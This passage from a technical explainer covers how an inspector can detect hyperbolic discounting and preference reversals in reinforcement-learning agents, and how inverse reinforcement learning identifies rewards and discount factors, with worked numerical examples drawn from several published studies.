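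Indifference points can also reveal a tendency to reverse that the ordinary test misses. In that test, an agent with k below 0.6 takes the 16 at every distance. Several of the published experiments use k = 0.05. If the inspector compares an immediate choice with one made five steps ahead, an agent with that value reverses only if the later reward is between 10.40 and 10.50. Even at fifty steps ahead, the range is only 10.14 to 10.50. Testing with 16 alone would find no reversal, but an accurate indifference point at each date would reveal the shift.

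### When the rewards are unknown

All of this assumes that the inspector knows how much the agent values each outcome, which someone who only watches it act usually doesn't know. Inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and much of its theory concerns what an observer cannot determine even with unlimited observations.

Skalse and Abate study resolute, naive and sophisticated agents with Boltzmann noise. They assume that the observer knows the discount function, the amount of noise, the agent's type and its exact probability of taking each action in each state. These probabilities depend only on differences between Q-values within a state, so adding the same number to every Q-value in that state does not change them. Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated agents, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if their Q-values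 differ by an amount that depends only on the state. For any choice of these amounts, one can construct a corresponding reward function by working backwards from the end of the episode. For resolute agents, whose behaviour can depend on the time, the exact characterisation is still open.

This ambiguity matters when reward functions that fit the behaviour lead to different recommendations. That doesn't happen under exponential discounting with the same γ, but it can when the agent discounts hyperbolically. Suppose an agent can take x now or wait one step for y, and an observer knows that it is hyperbolic with k = 1. It waits in half of the trials, so y/2 must equal x. The rewards could be 8 and 16, 0 and 0, or −8 and −16. An exponential planner with γ = 0.95 would wait in the first case, be indifferent in the second and act at once in the third. So even an observer who knows the agent's discounting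 exactly cannot work out what a more patient agent with the same rewards would do.

Skalse and Abate show that this problem is general. If two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away, the problem arises in every episodic environment where the agent's choice affects its chance of reaching some later, non-final state, a condition that nearly all episodic environments meet. If the functions first differ at a longer delay, the problem still arises in at least one environment. These results hold for all three types of agent.

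An inspector who wants to recover the discounting faces a harder problem, because the discount function is unknown too. In the example, the even split fits any weight d(1) above zero, with y = x/d(1). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a theorem that makes this precise for exponential agents with an entropy bonus for random choices. Take any policy that gives every action some chance, any γ below 1, and any list of values v for the states. Exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal with those values:

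r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × the expected v(s′),

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and λ is the strength of the bonus.

The reason is that n states and m actions give nm unknown rewards. The policy supplies only n(m − 1) independent numbers, since the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one value per state.

Since the theorem holds for every γ, a single policy in a single environment contains no information about the discount factor. An agent that takes one action nine times in ten might have γ = 0.99 and be heading for a distant reward, or it might equally have γ = 0 and receive 2.2λ more immediate reward for that action. Cao and colleagues point out that a popular family of reward-learning methods implicitly assumes γ = 0, meaning that the agent considers only its next reward.

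### Several environments or several discount rates

More varied observations can remove much of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues consider two agents that have the same reward function but either use different discount rates or act in environments where the same actions have different effects. If the observer knows both discount rates and both environments, and either the rates or the environments differ enough, the two policies determine the reward function up to a constant.

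In the example of x now or y one step later, suppose one agent has γ = 0.5, another has γ = 0.9, and both choose with β = 1. The first waits half of the time, so 0.5y − x = 0. The second has log odds of waiting of 6.4, so 0.9y − x = 6.4. Subtracting gives 0.4y = 6.4, so y = 16 and x = 8. If the discount factors were 0.50 and 0.51, the observer would divide by 0.01 instead of 0.4, which would multiply any error in the estimated log odds by 100 instead of 2.5. Cao and colleagues warn that this sensitivity matters in practice because observers estimate policies from finite data.

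That method needs the discount rates as an input. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) drop this requirement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. They observe several agents, called experts, that share one reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. Each additional expert adds more equations than unknowns, so enough experts should determine both the reward function and the discount factors.

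In their simplest task, two experts were too few to identify the discount factors. For every pair of discount factors on a fine grid, exactly one reward function, up to a constant, reproduced both experts' behaviour, and about 40 per cent of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted the behaviour, both in that task and in two others.

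These checks used exact policies. In the simplest task, one of Yao and colleagues' algorithms estimated the three discount factors as roughly 0, 0.35 and 1. It ranked the experts correctly by patience but got the values wrong. Yao and colleagues also assume that every expert discounts exponentially, so their method cannot detect a hyperbolic one.

An inspector can often do better by moving the rewards than by finding more agents. Suppose x and y are unknown, but the inspector knows that the same two rewards are on offer at several distances. With exponential discounting and Boltzmann noise, the logarithm of the odds of waiting is

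β(γ^(D+1) y − γ^D x) = γ^D × β(γy − x).

With exponential discounting, each extra step of delay multiplies the difference in value between the later and earlier rewards by γ. The ratio between successive differences therefore gives γ without knowledge of x, y or β, unless the agent is indifferent and the difference is zero. For rewards of 10 and 16 with γ = 0.95 and β = 1, the later reward's value minus the earlier one's is 5.20, 4.94 and 4.69 at D = 0, 1 and 2. For a hyperbolic agent with k = 1, the differences are −2, 0.33 and 0.67. This change of sign rules out every exponential function of delay, whatever the rewards are. With present bias, the ratio differs from γ between D = 0 and D = 1 and equals γ after that.

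This is consistent with the theorem of Cao and colleagues, which allows a different reward for every action in every state. Knowing that the same two rewards appear at each distance rules out most of those possibilities. The calculation relies on the noise having this form and staying constant, so the change of sign is more reliable evidence than the exact ratio.

### Comparing short clips

An agent's or a person's judgement about which of two clips of behaviour is better can also give information about discounting. Developers use such comparisons from humans to train reward functions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines when these comparisons reveal the discount factor.

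The usual model assumes that the judge adds up the discounted rewards inside each clip. If a clip is one step long, it contains a single undelayed reward, so changing the discount factor γ cannot affect the comparison. According to Knox and colleagues, the best-known applications to language models used one-step clips. Even unlimited comparisons of this kind would not determine γ, so the developer has to choose it separately.

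Knox and colleagues propose a different model, in which the judge prefers the clip that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour. The preference therefore also depends on what could happen after the clip, and so on γ. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this type identify a reward function and a discount factor that lead to the same best policies as the true ones, but this discount factor need not equal the true γ. For example, if the only choice is between a reward of 10 now and 16 one step later, every γ above 0.625 leads to the same policy. The model also requires a judge who can recognise the best behaviour, which is a strong assumption in difficult tasks.

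### Working back from a path

Evans and colleagues try to infer together what the agent values, how steeply it discounts, whether it is naive or sophisticated, how noisy its choices are and what it believes. Their method starts with a range of possible agents, calculates how likely each would be to take the observed path, and weights them accordingly.

If the walker knows the streets but sets out for the vegetarian café and ends up in the doughnut shop, the method finds two main explanations. Either the walker's choices are very noisy, or it is naive. A naive walker must value the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

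The steepness of discounting and the value of the café are hard to separate. In the version where a doughnut worth 10 is five steps away and the café is one step past it, a naive agent with k = 1 takes this path if the café is worth between 11.67 and 20. With k = 2, the range is 11.82 to 30. Both agents would take the path if the café were worth 16, so we cannot determine k from the path alone.

The path has more possible explanations if the walker can hold false beliefs. The walker might not know that a nearer doughnut shop is open, or might prefer the doughnuts at the second one. Evans and colleagues found that both their model and human judges rated such explanations above time inconsistency when they had no other evidence about the agent. This is because a naive agent takes this path only if its values fall within a narrow range, whereas a false belief explains it more easily.

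Several paths together give more evidence of what the agent values. In one test, the agent chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the 50 human judges agreed. A probability of 0.59 is barely better than even, although the full model included the right kind of agent among its options. The probability rose when Evans and colleagues gave high noise a lower prior probability, so the result depends on the observer's prior assumptions.

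### Working back from the moment of a switch

Schultheis and colleagues take the opposite approach, assuming that the observer knows the rewards and wants the discount function. Their data are the moments when an agent switches from one action to another. Both actions must have the same value then, so the method fits discount parameters that make the two values as close as possible at every observed switch.

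The investment problem described earlier shows how this works, if the interest rate i stays constant and the account has no cap. Let the agent's chance of surviving to time t be 1/(1 + t/b)^a. After surviving to time t, it can expect to survive for a further (b + t)/(a − 1), so it switches from spending to investing at

t = (a − 1)/i − b.

An agent with a = 3 and b = 1 switches at time 3 when the interest rate is 0.5. An agent with a = 4 and b = 3 switches at the same time, so one switch time cannot determine both parameters. At an interest rate of 0.25, the first agent switches at time 7 and the second at time 9. Observing an agent's switch times at two interest rates therefore identifies both a and b.

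Schultheis and colleagues tested their method on noisy simulated switching times in the investment problem and the problem of moving along a line. In both, the fit was best near the true parameters. They did not apply the method to people or separately trained agents.

The method assumes clock-based discounting. At an interest rate of 0.5, an agent that restarted its discounting at every moment would never switch to investing, so an inspector should check how the agent counts delay before using switching times to estimate its parameters.

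### Using an exponential model of a hyperbolic agent

If the aim is only to predict choices, a well-chosen exponential model may be good enough. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that nudges a person towards a distant goal, such as finishing a course of physiotherapy, when a nearer distraction tempts them. The program needs a model of the person to decide when a nudge is necessary. The people in the study are simulated and discount hyperbolically.

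Moore and colleagues propose an exponential model with

γ = 1/(1 + k),

which matches the hyperbola's weight at a delay of one step. They prove that, in a simplified setting, this model predicts the distraction whenever the hyperbolic person would choose it. A program that also assumes its nudges are as effective as possible therefore never omits one that the person needs, though it may send some needlessly. The older approximation γ = e^(−k), based on the average hazard rate, has the same guarantee but is more impatient, so it causes more unnecessary nudges. With k = 1, the two values are 0.50 and 0.37.

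In simulations where the program also had to learn how the environment worked, the hyperbolic model predicted the value of the person's options more accurately than the exponential one, but it led to more missed nudges and a lower overall score. When the program was given a model of the environment from the start, the hyperbolic model did as well as a program with complete information, so its lower score came from errors in the learned environment rather than from hyperbolic discounting. The exponential model took far less computation.

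However, the approximation cannot detect reversals. With k = 1 and γ = 0.5, it predicts that the person will take the 10 over the 16 at every distance. This is right only when the 10 is immediate; at any greater distance, the person prefers the 16. The error is on the safe side for a program that sends nudges, but it misses the period in which the person would agree to commit to the larger reward. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they left preference reversal out of their model, and that it is unclear whether an exponential model could be used to plan such commitments. They also take k as given, so an inspector would have to measure it first.

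An exponential model can even fit perfectly when few dates matter, as in Moghimi and colleagues' investment problem with two goals. Such a fit shows only that the task did not depend on the weights where the two discount functions differ.

### Controlling the rewards, or only watching

An inspector who sets the rewards can test for reversals directly by having the agent choose between the same two rewards, each due at a fixed time, once in advance and again later. The result holds only for the amounts, delays and situations tested. An agent that adds several kinds of reward, each with its own discount factor, can show no reversals when both options offer the same kind but reverse when they offer different kinds. The inspector should therefore repeat the test for each pair of reward types listed in the training record.

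Someone who only watches an agent has to be more cautious about concluding that it does or doesn't reverse its preferences. A switch from a larger, later goal to a smaller, sooner one may be a response to new information, as with the blackbird that found no ripe fruit. The absence of switches proves little, because a sophisticated agent avoids situations where its ranking would change. Taking a detour or giving up reward to remove an option may reveal such an agent, but false beliefs can also explain a detour.

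The most useful evidence for an observer is how the agent chooses between the same pair of rewards at different distances, which ordinary logs may record by chance. If the agent mostly picks the later reward from afar and mostly picks the sooner one close up, it does not discount both exponentially at a single fixed rate, however much it values each. To tell whether it also abandons its plans, the observer needs evidence of what it planned, such as stored Q-values or a search tree.

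Getting the reward function from the developer would help even more. If the watcher knows that the rewards are 10 and 16, a single clear choice of the immediate 10 shows that d(1) is below 0.625, so γ is below 0.625 if the agent is exponential, or k is above 0.6 if it is hyperbolic. If the watcher doesn't know the rewards, the same choice is compatible with any discount function.
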